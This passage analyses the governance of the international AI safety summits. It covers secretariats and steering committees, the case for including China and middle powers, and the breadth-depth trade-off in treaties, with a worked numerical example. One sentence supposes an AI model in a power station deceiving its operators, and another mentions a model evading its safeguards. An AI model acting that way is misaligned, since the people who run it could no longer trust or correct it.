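A *steering committee*, an international group that sets priorities for the whole series, would take more power away from the host. No single host could quietly drop the Bletchley list, though the committee could still drop it openly. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of 16 members that includes the United States, China and the EU, and those three would have trouble agreeing that developers must prove a model safe before release. After January 2025 the American government would probably have wanted that proposal removed. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, has used such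 a committee, and Velasco and colleagues warn that the arrangement fails when members from outside government have no real influence.

Having a committee pick the main subjects would reduce enthusiasm more than the other models, because a head of government would be lending prestige to an agenda someone else had chosen. Leaders might also stay away if officials had already settled everything important. But a committee that included the major AI powers could give those powers a stronger reason to send someone senior.

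Velasco and colleagues choose coordinated succession, but their proposal borrows heavily from the steering committee. A troika of hosts would work from a multi-year plan. The core group's committee would update that plan and set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host chose the wider subjects. They add that hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". This makes the proposal easier for a host to accept, but it leaves a large gap, because a future host could let the committee put safety standards on the agenda and then publish a declaration that ignored them.

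UVEK and EDA noted in 2025 that an informal troika already exists. Contacts between hosts helped settle who would host next, but they did not carry the stricter Bletchley proposals forward. A troika would need a written plan to do that, and the hosts would have to publish it so that others could see when they departed from it.

### A secretariat and meetings between summits

The Bletchley list also suffered because nobody was responsible for it. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's primary authors, led the British government's work on AI, including the first summit, as an adviser to the prime minister. He left that post when the government changed in July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit. A secretariat would have kept some of his knowledge, even without the power to choose subjects.

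Velasco and colleagues describe three versions:

- With light coordination, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with a small working group. This is cheap and keeps the host happy, but records get lost, and the Bletchley list could easily disappear again.
- A hybrid secretariat has a small team that stays from one summit to the next, alongside staff the host appoints. The team could report each year on what had happened to every deferred policy. The host would lose little control but might face some awkward questions.
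- A formal secretariat is independent and permanent, with its own staff and funding. It would be the most reliable way to keep the list in view, but governments would first have to agree on who paid for it and where it sat. China might not trust one run by the OECD, for instance, because it is not a member.

They recommend the hybrid, which seems the best value of the three because a small organisation can keep track of eight proposals. Usually governments sign a treaty, the treaty creates a secretariat, and the secretariat organises conferences, as happened with the UN's climate meetings. The AI summits began before any treaty or secretariat existed for them, so anyone who wants a secretariat now has to persuade governments that are used to managing without one.

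Velasco and colleagues also want an interim meeting between annual summits, where ministers and technical experts from the core group would check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. Proposals such as failure rates or testing during training would suit this kind of meeting much better than a leaders' plenary. An interim meeting in the second half of 2024 could have discussed the thresholds that the Seoul ministers wanted ready for Paris. The main drawback would be that governments outside the core group might arrive at the annual summit to find the serious work already done.

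Meetings of this kind could make leaders less necessary, but could also leave the main summit free for the publicity that hosts want. Velasco and colleagues are unsure how much hosts' freedom contributed to the early successes. They credit it with winning political support, but add that the support may have come from the personal efforts of leaders in Britain and France. If so, a moderate set of rules might reduce enthusiasm less than hosts fear.

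Governments have moved more slowly than the memo proposed. It called for naming the next three hosts and starting work on a secretariat within six months. A year after the memo was published, Switzerland was still waiting for India to confirm it as the next host.

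## The case for broad coalitions

A secretariat or a written plan would make the summits more consistent, but governments would still have to agree on who should take part. Many people want broad participation, but they can mean different things by it. Some want to include *rival powers*, chiefly the United States and China. Some want *many states*, most of which have no frontier AI company. Others want *participants from outside government*, such as companies, researchers, trade unions and charities.

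A meeting can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others. Talks between American and Chinese officials alone would include rivals but only two states. Rishi Sunak's closed session at Bletchley Park included companies and civil society, but its eleven governments were all on friendly terms. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal on frontier AI with 22 signatories, who did not include Donald Trump or Xi Jinping.

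Several of the reasons for including China came up at a small workshop in 2023, before Britain had published detailed aims for the first summit. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held the workshop without government involvement. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Garfinkel and Heim wrote up the discussion in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which they said was not a consensus statement.

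The experts at the workshop listed six useful things the summit could produce: joint statements by governments, the beginnings of new international institutions, publicity for British policies, promises from AI companies, a better understanding of the risks, and an agreement to meet every year. Several thought these results would be more valuable if China took part. One attendee thought Britain should not invite China.

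The argument for broad coalitions has five premises, though few of its supporters rely on all of them.

### The risks cross borders

Garfinkel and Heim argued that global AI governance would probably fail if it never included China. In their view, careless development there could threaten every other country, and controls on chip exports would only delay the most dangerous models. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members were experts serving in a personal capacity, made a more general version of the argument in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It wrote that AI crosses borders and that no state or group of states will be able to control it as it spreads.

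Developers largely determine a model's abilities during training, and the model keeps those abilities wherever people use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, and if it can, somebody can make them in any country where the model is available. That country can prosecute the user, but it has little power over a foreign developer.

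Far fewer countries build advanced models than use them. South Korea's science ministry, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. A rule that covered only American companies would miss about two-fifths of those models, and adding Chinese companies would reduce that to less than a tenth. These proportions are only a rough guide, since a notable model isn't necessarily dangerous, but they suggest that this premise is mainly a reason to include two governments and a much weaker reason to include ninety. The premise would apply to more states if they learned to build frontier models or if developers moved to places with lax rules.

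Opponents reply that Beijing would not keep its word, as Liz Truss argued during the 2023 quarrel over China's invitation. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem that would exist even if every government were honest. They write that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without such checks, other governments would find it hard to tell whether China was complying.

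Singer (2024) argues in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that some agreements would serve China's own interests. No government wants AI to help terrorists build a biological weapon, or a model in one of its power stations to deceive the people who run it. He suggests that governments agree on how their AI safety authorities would contact each other in an emergency, and that they fund research into verifying safety tests without spreading dangerous knowledge.

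How much a broken promise matters depends on what other governments gave up in return. If the United States limited the training of its own models because China had promised to do the same, Chinese cheating could be very harmful. None of the summit declarations includes such an exchange. The objection is therefore a good argument against an unverified treaty on training, but a weak reason to keep China out of a summit.

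By 2026 the same doubt applied to the United States. According to Gopal and Manjunath's *Can India bell the AI cat?*, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Wilkinson and colleagues think the American government has no incentive to restrict its AI industry through international agreements, because it can regulate at home if it wants to. Hosts that invited only reliable governments would have to leave out both of the countries that matter most.

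Another objection is that talks with a rival could increase the danger, because officials or scientists might reveal something that helps it build more capable models. Singer accepts that some exchanges are too risky. He wants Britain to review each technical exchange beforehand, and thinks it has the expertise to do so. Most summit business could continue under this approach, since ministers can discuss emergency contacts without describing how a model works. Reviews would not help much with test results, which are both useful and sensitive. The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict certain subjects, but a poor reason to exclude a government from discussing the others.

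### Excluded states resist and build rival forums

Some experts at the GovAI workshop expected China to be more inclined to reject rules that Western governments had begun to write without it. Later events support only part of this prediction.

Including China in the summits did not stop it from setting up alternatives. Britain had already invited China to Bletchley Park when Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China later endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi one. In July 2026, five months after the New Delhi endorsement, it launched the most recent of its own forums, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members.

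A supporter of the premise could reply that China was only partly included. It was not part of the testing session at Bletchley Park, the G7 or the OECD, and the United States was restricting its access to chips at the same time. Fuller inclusion might have worked better, but it seems at least as likely that a country of China's size wants forums it can lead, however fully others include it in theirs.

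Smaller states rarely have the money or influence to found a rival organisation, but they can join one. Kazakhstan joined China's organisation and signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, but it may not be able to stay in both. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft US State Department letter telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

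If Washington starts to demand exclusivity, a summit that both powers attend would become more valuable to countries like Kazakhstan, because they could attend without choosing a side. This reason for including rivals is more modest than the hope of preventing new forums, but it is better supported by evidence.

### Most countries have no seat in the G7 or the OECD

China and most other countries belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. GovAI's attendees expected China to be left out of important discussions by default in both bodies and at any meeting the United States called. They thought the UN was open enough but might struggle to make progress, so the British summit was perhaps the only opportunity to make progress with China included.

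The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI tried to measure how far the problem extended beyond China. It took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the 193 UN member states had joined:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
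- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' text (2024)

It found that 118 countries had joined none of them, 21 had joined one, and only seven had joined them all. The absences were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
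| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were in all seven initiatives. They are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have had a full score.

The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what the advisory body left out. The body did not count regional agreements, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from the UN agency UNESCO, or two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, so a country could have taken part in all the UN's work on AI and still be among the 118. China is not among them because it had endorsed the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Its complaint is therefore about particular groups, whereas most African states were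 missing from nearly every initiative the body counted.

The count is also out of date. Only 75 countries had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in 2024, and 89 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, so at least a dozen of the signatories must have come from outside the 75. Signing does not mean they influenced the text. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, credits India and the African Union with an active role in Paris but finds that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance.

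A small club can also invite guests, so its membership list slightly understates whom it hears. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7's discussions in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But China was not among the five, the club picks its guests afresh each year, and guests have less control over the result than members do.

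### Wide participation gives legitimacy and helps adoption

One of the two claims in this premise is about fairness. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says people should have a meaningful role in decisions about technology that affects them. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warns that a few companies in a few countries could otherwise impose the effects of AI on most people without giving them any say. The fairness claim does not depend on whether wide participation produces better rules.

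The other, more practical claim is that governments will more readily adopt rules at home if they helped to write them. Garfinkel and Heim thought China, for example, would more readily adopt a framework if it could see itself as a "co-creator".

The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that states outside Europe can join, gives some support to the practical claim. Eleven non-member states helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD countries, with none from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Schwab and colleagues report that take-up among non-members has since varied considerably by region. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the council's AI committee in 2025, after the text was final. However, the governments most interested in a treaty are also the most likely to join the negotiations, so their interest might explain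 both why they took part and why they are willing to join the treaty.

Evidence from national rules is less encouraging. Schwab and colleagues examined how twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, regulate general-purpose AI. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which ranged from assessing severe risks to reporting serious incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many of these governments had taken part in the summits and other international processes, where they seem to have picked up common terms more readily than common obligations.

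Critics of China's invitation also argued that it would give standing to a repressive government. China's attendance could add to both governments' legitimacy, since it let Britain call its summit global and let China present itself as a responsible author of safety rules. China also spoke on behalf of countries that Britain had not invited when Wu Zhaohui called for developing countries to have more "representation and voice", as reported in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

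The objection that summits legitimize authoritarian governments applies more to smaller states than to China. China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and hardly needed the Bletchley Park summit for legitimacy. The objection also applies more to hosts than to guests. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, will gain far more standing from running the 2028 summit than China did from attending the two-day meeting at Bletchley.

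The claim about fairness faces a further difficulty because a government can attend without speaking for the people AI affects. The New Delhi summit drew more governments and a bigger crowd than any earlier summit, but Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions about lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists. The main speakers hardly mentioned India's vast technology workforce, which coding tools might replace. Perrigo also cited reports that the authorities had evicted homeless people from the road to the venue.

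Including many states is therefore no substitute for including people outside government, but inviting those people does not give them much power. Natorski finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still control the agenda and the negotiations, and decide what to carry out, even in forums that describe themselves as open to all kinds of participant.

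Outsiders can still contribute information and ideas. Companies hold most of the data about what models can do and how they fail, so governments need them at the summits whether or not their presence is fair. Researchers can raise proposals that officials might not. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park, called for a network of national safety institutes in his closing remarks. Six months later the leaders at Seoul took up the same idea, in a session that did not include China.

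### Inclusion works best early

Garfinkel and Heim reported a worry that Chinese AI policy would soon lose its "plasticity". Once China had written its own rules and made its own statements, it would have less reason to adopt anyone else's, so inviting it to a later summit might achieve much less than inviting it to the first. Fynn Heide, a GovAI researcher who studied Chinese AI policy, argued that the summit could have a good influence on China.

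A year after the Bletchley Park summit, Singer could point to several changes that fitted this hope. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to keep AI under human control. A major Communist Party policy document in 2024 had linked AI safety with national security, and a study guide that Xi helped to edit made the same link. Chinese leaders also regularly praised the summit.

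These changes came after the summit, but it may not have caused them. Prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on AI risk by the time of the GovAI workshop, so concern was growing in China anyway. Officials may also praise a meeting they attended just to be polite.

The American record is a bigger problem for the premise that early inclusion builds loyalty. The United States helped Britain start the summit series, but weeks after a new president took office, it refused to sign the Paris statement. Evidently, an administration feels little loyalty to a text its predecessor helped write. Early inclusion may work better in China, where the same leadership has stayed in power throughout the series.

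The workshop's lone dissenter thought Chinese participation could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim described three ways this might happen: other governments and organisations might be less keen to come, there might be more disagreements, and some subjects might be off limits with Chinese officials in the room. These risks are greatest at a first meeting, because a host whose first summit achieves nothing will struggle to persuade anyone to attend another. The dissenter's view therefore directly challenges the claim that early participation is best.

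Garfinkel and Heim suggested that smaller side meetings could reduce the drawbacks of broad attendance, and Britain's closed session was roughly that kind of meeting. The dissenter's fear that the talks would be less productive looks exaggerated, since governments still agreed on the strongly worded Bletchley Declaration with China taking part. The fear that some subjects would be off-limits was better founded, since Britain decided it could not discuss testing with China present.

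### The argument from middle powers

Since 2025, some supporters of broad coalitions have stopped waiting for the United States and China. They hope that other fairly influential countries, known as middle powers, can act together first. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has influence as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks. Others define middle powers by wealth, population or military strength.

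The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is the clearest attempt so far to build a broad coalition. Its signatories want companies to test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa among the countries whose leaders signed at the launch, but the leaders of Britain and France did not.

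Twenty-two countries have called for international oversight of AI under human control, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes to build enough momentum for the United States and China to join later, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026, in Greek). He and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development. Although the appeal is broad, Støre also wants the smaller G7 and G20 to take up the subject because he considers them more focused than the UN.

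Middle powers could influence the superpowers in at least three ways. One is to make companies meet safety requirements before they can sell to a large combined market. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their requirements include tests before release and independent audits. They also want middle powers to bring agreed limits on frontier AI to the Geneva summit.

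Whether this would make models safer depends on what the rules cover. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement on this point about EU law. A company can cheaply write extra documents for European customers and sell the same model everywhere else without them. But if a rule requires changes to the model itself, the company may prefer to make them once for the whole world. Market access is therefore a promising way to spread safety measures that are built into a model, but a weak way to spread documentation requirements.

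Middle powers could also act as mediators. Gopal and Manjunath compare them to the eight non-aligned countries at the 1962 Geneva disarmament talks, which proposed a compromise on nuclear testing. Those countries had no nuclear weapons, but they had numbers and legitimacy, and they offered both superpowers a way to agree without losing face. The next year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has similarly offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States and China.

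The precedent is encouraging but limited. The three nuclear powers all wanted a treaty, and they negotiated the final one among themselves in Moscow. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Mediators can help governments that already want an agreement, but Trump and Xi have not yet shown that they want one.

Supply chains may be a third source of influence. Europe, Japan and South Korea make chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips that the American industry needs. Brookings warns against using these to pressure the United States, which could retaliate by restricting access to advanced chips. But American dependence on these supplies still gives Washington a reason to treat these countries with some restraint.

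Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that any of this will affect how companies develop frontier AI. In *What AI Summits Are For*, he writes that governance of the technology will take place in America and China for the foreseeable future, and that both will resist outside attempts to control it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) would rather see middle powers compete to adapt AI to their governments and economies. Leicht still thinks summits are useful because countries can learn what is coming and make deals there. This is a reason to invite many states and the companies they depend on, but it is unrelated to common rules.

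Middle powers also struggle to act together. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to do so, but nine months later the response was patchy, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. Governments disagree on which countries count as middle powers, and Brazil, South Africa and India have little wish to follow Canada. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* points out that Canada also went to a summit without a functioning AI law. Wilkinson and colleagues think middle powers have become less interested in regulation because they fear losing access to frontier technology.

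These objections count heavily against the hope that middle powers will soon force the superpowers to accept limits, but less against quieter preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis, and recommend having draft treaties and agreed limits ready for that moment. Middle powers could write those drafts now without anyone's permission, though putting them into force would be harder. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards, but that it needs both the United States and China on board.

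### Which premises support which kind of breadth

| Premise | Rival powers | Many states | People outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks cross borders | Strong support, for the United States and China | Weak while so few countries build frontier models | Supports including the companies that build them |
| Excluded states build rival forums | Some support, though China built its own after being included | Weak, since small states mostly join other people's forums | None |
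| Most countries lack seats in the G7 and OECD | Supports including China | Strong support | None |
| Participation brings legitimacy and adoption | Some support on adoption | Strong on fairness, thin on adoption | Strong on fairness, if they have real influence |
| Inclusion works best early | Plausible for China, doubtful for the United States | Some support where governments have yet to write their rules | Little evidence either way |

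The best reason to include rivals is safety, because a host that mainly wants to reduce severe risks needs the United States, China and the leading companies, and gains much less from the sixtieth or ninetieth government. Fairness is the best reason to include many states. A host that wants everyone affected to have a say needs those governments, and also needs to hear from people they do not represent. Under the middle-power argument, a large group without the superpowers could serve both aims, but only if it can eventually persuade them to join.

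## Wide or deep: the trade-off and designs that combine both

The main worry about broad coalitions is that each additional government may want something removed from the agreement. The agreement then loses *depth*, meaning how much it requires members to do beyond what they would have done anyway. A promise to keep an existing law adds no depth, however strict the law is. Political scientists have studied this problem since 1980, mostly in trade and environmental treaties, and they disagree about when it occurs.

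### Why large groups may agree on less

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious program". If an agreement needs everyone's consent, it can be no stricter than the least enthusiastic party will accept. An extra member can therefore weaken such an agreement but can't make it stricter. A group of ninety governments is more likely than a group of ten to include a very reluctant one.

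Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), point out that the law holds only under certain conditions. It applies to decisions that need unanimity, but some international bodies vote by majority. It also assumes that governments that fail to agree will each go their own way, but an older arrangement often stays in force. They add that the order of voting can change the result, and that unanimity does not always favour the weakest option.

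The AI summits do not strictly need unanimity either. France published the Paris statement without the United States or Britain. Underdal's law therefore constrains a summit only if the host wants a reluctant government's signature badly enough to weaken the declaration.

Underdal's successors recommended small groups, though they had different members in mind. David Victor applied Underdal's law to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006), he argued that the key agreements should include fewer countries, chosen for their importance. He later criticised the UN's attempt at a universal treaty in Copenhagen and, in *The New Politics of Climate Change*, called for smaller groups that used more flexible legal instruments.

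Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that an organisation which starts with few members tends to end up deeper than one which starts with many. They thought it should begin with the states most committed to cooperation and admit others as they become more willing.

Victor would start with the countries that matter most, even if they are reluctant, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would start with those keenest to cooperate. In climate policy or AI, the two approaches could produce almost opposite lists of countries.

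### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the case for starting small to one assumption, that every member must adopt the same policy. He illustrates the Downs model with eleven states, numbered from most to least cooperative. Members choose a single policy by majority vote, so they adopt the one the middle member prefers. If all eleven join, that is state 6's policy, but if only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3's, which is much stricter.

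Oddly, under this assumption states 1 and 2 could relax their policies to state 3's level and still comply. The assumption also doesn't fit many real treaties. For example, the Kyoto Protocol gave each member a different limit on greenhouse gases.

Gilligan's alternative lets each state accept a different obligation. Suppose three countries share a polluted sea, and two of them care about it much more than the third. The third wants to keep polluting but doesn't want the other two to pollute more, so they gain nothing by relaxing their own limits to bring it in. All three are better off if the first two accept strict limits and the third accepts a loose one that is still below its current level of pollution.

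He worked this out as a bargaining game. Each state *i* chooses an amount of pollution *x* and has a preferred amount *z*. It would like everyone else to emit nothing, so its utility is:

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ x_j², summed over all the other states *j*

A state picked at random proposes a treaty, naming the members and a pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, another randomly picked state makes a proposal in the next round. Once all have accepted, members that find somebody cheating go back to polluting as much as they like for a fixed period.

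In one of Gilligan's examples, four states prefer to emit 1 unit each and a fifth prefers 2, so they emit 6 in total without a treaty. In a treaty among all five, the fifth state cuts its pollution to 1.34, the proposer to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each. The total is about 2.2. If the four greener states exclude the fifth, it still emits 2, the proposer emits 0.47 and the other three emit 0.33 each. The total is then about 3.5.

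The smaller treaty is therefore worse even among its own members, three of whom cut their pollution by less than they would if the fifth state joined. The fifth state's cut makes the others better off, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts before they would rather reject the treaty. In this model, adding a member never loosens the limits on the states the proposer invites.

The result depends on the assumption that a single refusal stops the treaty for that round. This is the only reason the fifth state joins, since it would do better outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts while making none of its own. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, because real treaties usually come into force before every relevant state has ratified them. Governments at an AI summit are even freer to refuse, because the host can publish a declaration the same day without them.

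His model includes only the states relevant to the problem, so it also doesn't support inviting everyone. He notes that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea doesn't need countries without a coast on it. Similarly, a treaty on training frontier models would have little need for countries where no company trains such models.

The trade-off returns when members need a single policy. A currency union, for example, has one money supply, and Gilligan found that European governments argued about admitting only a "hard core" of countries to theirs. AI governance includes some issues that need a single policy and some that don't. Governments need a common method if they want to compare test results, but they don't all have to test the same number of models or impose the same penalties.

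Evidence from actual agreements does not settle the question. Gilligan's best examples are the 1947 trade agreement (GATT), which was open to some very protectionist states, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The protocol began with 29 countries and the European Community, which together used 82 per cent of the chemicals it covered.

Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off exists when a group of states makes its first trade deal, because a larger group starts with more varied preferences. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up deals. If the same holds for AI, combining many members with strict commitments was hardest at the first summit. But later hosts changed the guests and the subjects, so those summits were not follow-ups in quite the same sense.

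Setting different obligations for each member also has a drawback. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives, because it offers the same terms to states that find compliance easy and states that find it hard. Separate agreements fit each state better, but someone has to negotiate each one. A host with a few months and a small staff will be tempted to circulate one text.

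### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, five states are negotiating rules on frontier AI. Each has a ceiling, the strictest rule it would accept on a scale from 0 to 10.

| State | Strictest rule it accepts | Share of frontier computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 45% |
| B | 3 | 45% |
| C | 5 | 5% |
| D | 8 | 3% |
| E | 9 | 2% |

If all five states must follow one rule, it can be no stricter than 2, which is A's ceiling. If C, D and E form a club, they can agree on 5. The simplest way to compare these arrangements is to add up the strictness each member accepts, counting states outside the agreement as zero. The club then scores 15, and the rule for all five scores 10.

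But most of the computing power is outside the club. Weighting the strictness in each state by its share of computing power gives the club a score of 5 × 0.10, or 0.5. The common rule covers all the computing power and scores 2.0.

| Arrangement | Added up over states | Weighted by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| C, D and E follow a rule of 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| A and B follow a rule of 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
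| All five follow a rule of 2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| All follow a rule of 2, and C, D and E go up to 5 | 19 | 2.3 |
| Each state goes up to its own ceiling | 27 | 2.92 |

A and B achieve almost as much on their own as all five do under a common rule, although the club has more members than they do and a stronger rule. Victor's advice leads to the agreement between A and B, and the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom leads, at least at first, to the club. Both groups are small, but A and B score more than three times as much as the club on the weighted measure, so who joins can matter more than how many do.

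Gilligan's solution, in which each state accepts its own ceiling, gives the best result. B's move from 2 to 3 adds 0.45, almost half of the improvement over the common rule. D and E make much larger concessions, but together these add only 0.32.

A and B stand loosely for the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI computing power. The equal split is unrealistic, since by most estimates the American share is several times China's. If A had 75 per cent and B 15, the last row would fall from 2.92 to 2.62, while the club would still score 0.5 and the common rule 2.0. The order of the five arrangements would not change.

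The two largest states have the lowest ceilings because strict rules on frontier AI weigh most on the countries where the companies are based. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, describes rules that would apply only above a threshold of computing power, set in 2024 at around 10²⁶ operations for a training run. A country where nobody trains models of that size would give up almost nothing by signing up to such a rule, so its signature would be little evidence of how much the rule achieved.

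### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone keeps their promises. In practice, A might agree to 2 and deliver 1, or B might keep its promises only while A does. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, distinguishes what members agree to on paper from how far they cooperate. A small group that checks its members' behaviour may therefore do better than its rule suggests.

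AI safety agreements are particularly hard to enforce. In Gilligan's model, states punish a cheat by returning to their old policies, which is plausible for tariffs. But if the American government discovered untested Chinese models, it would not make anyone safer by letting its own companies skip their tests. Governments would need another penalty, such as cutting off access to chips or markets.

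The example also assumes fixed ceilings, so it leaves out persuasion. If discussions with the other four raised A's ceiling from 2 to 3, the common rule would rise to 3 and score 3.0, slightly more than the earlier score with every state at its own ceiling. A broad meeting that produces a weak text could therefore still be worthwhile if it changes one important government's mind. The club could also raise A's ceiling from outside, for example by showing that strict testing does not ruin companies.

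The example also leaves out the value of shared information. A government that learns how a model evaded its safeguards can use that knowledge without agreeing to any rule. This is a reason to include states that would agree to very little, although some information is too sensitive to share widely.

Finally, a single scale doesn't show which kind of strictness an agreement has. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that a choice between depth and participation is too simple, because depth has several dimensions. An agreement can have very specific obligations and no monitoring, or vague obligations and close monitoring. Strictness is also not quite the same as depth. If A already had a domestic rule of 2, the common rule would change nothing there, so the agreement would deserve no credit for A's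 45 per cent of computing power.

### Inner and outer groups

A two-track summit is based on the fourth arrangement in the example, in which everyone follows a mild rule and some states go further. Proposals for such summits differ in who sets the entry criteria, what influence the outer group has, and how a state can join the inner group.

| Design | Who sets the criteria | Influence of the outer group | How a state moves inward |
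|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin two-track summit | Not settled, though core members are the likeliest | Little on frontier AI | Periodic review, with no set procedure |
| Twin tracks at Bletchley Park and Seoul | The host | Endorses its own texts, but not the small group's | The host invites it |
| Belfield's chip agreement | An international agency | Not settled | The agency certifies its rules on frontier AI |
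| Europe's monetary union | The EU's member states | Keeps its votes on other EU business | It meets published economic tests |

### The Oxford Martin core group

Velasco and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for the summits, a two-track design, in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A core group would work on cross-border risks and on aligning national rules, while the wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. They suggest four possible criteria for membership in the core group: a country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over developers of the most advanced systems, concentration of expert talent, and existing or planned regulation.

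On that basis it names sixteen potential members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven of them, all except China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the Emirates, were in Rishi Sunak's closed session at Bletchley Park.

All sixteen had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The thirteen original endorsers not on the list are Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The core therefore has no member from Africa or Latin America, and the EU and five of its member states hold six of the sixteen places.

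The criteria don't clearly lead to this list, because Velasco and colleagues join them with "and/or" and set no minimum for any of them. A strict test of jurisdiction over leading developers would admit only a handful of countries, while a loose test of talent or planned regulation could admit Israel, Switzerland or Brazil. The sixteen look more like a sensible guess at who ought to be there than the result of a rule, so a country left out could fairly ask why.

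The memo does not specify who would decide on the criteria. Its steering committee would consist of core members, so they would probably judge new applicants. That would give them a reason to keep the group small, since each newcomer would reduce their influence.

The wider group would have little say over frontier AI. The host would set the group's agenda, and the host or the steering committee would choose its members. Velasco and colleagues also recommend concentrating political declarations on the core track. A government in the wider group might produce a useful project on AI in farming or medicine, but it would have to ask a core member to raise any concern about a model that helped people make weapons.

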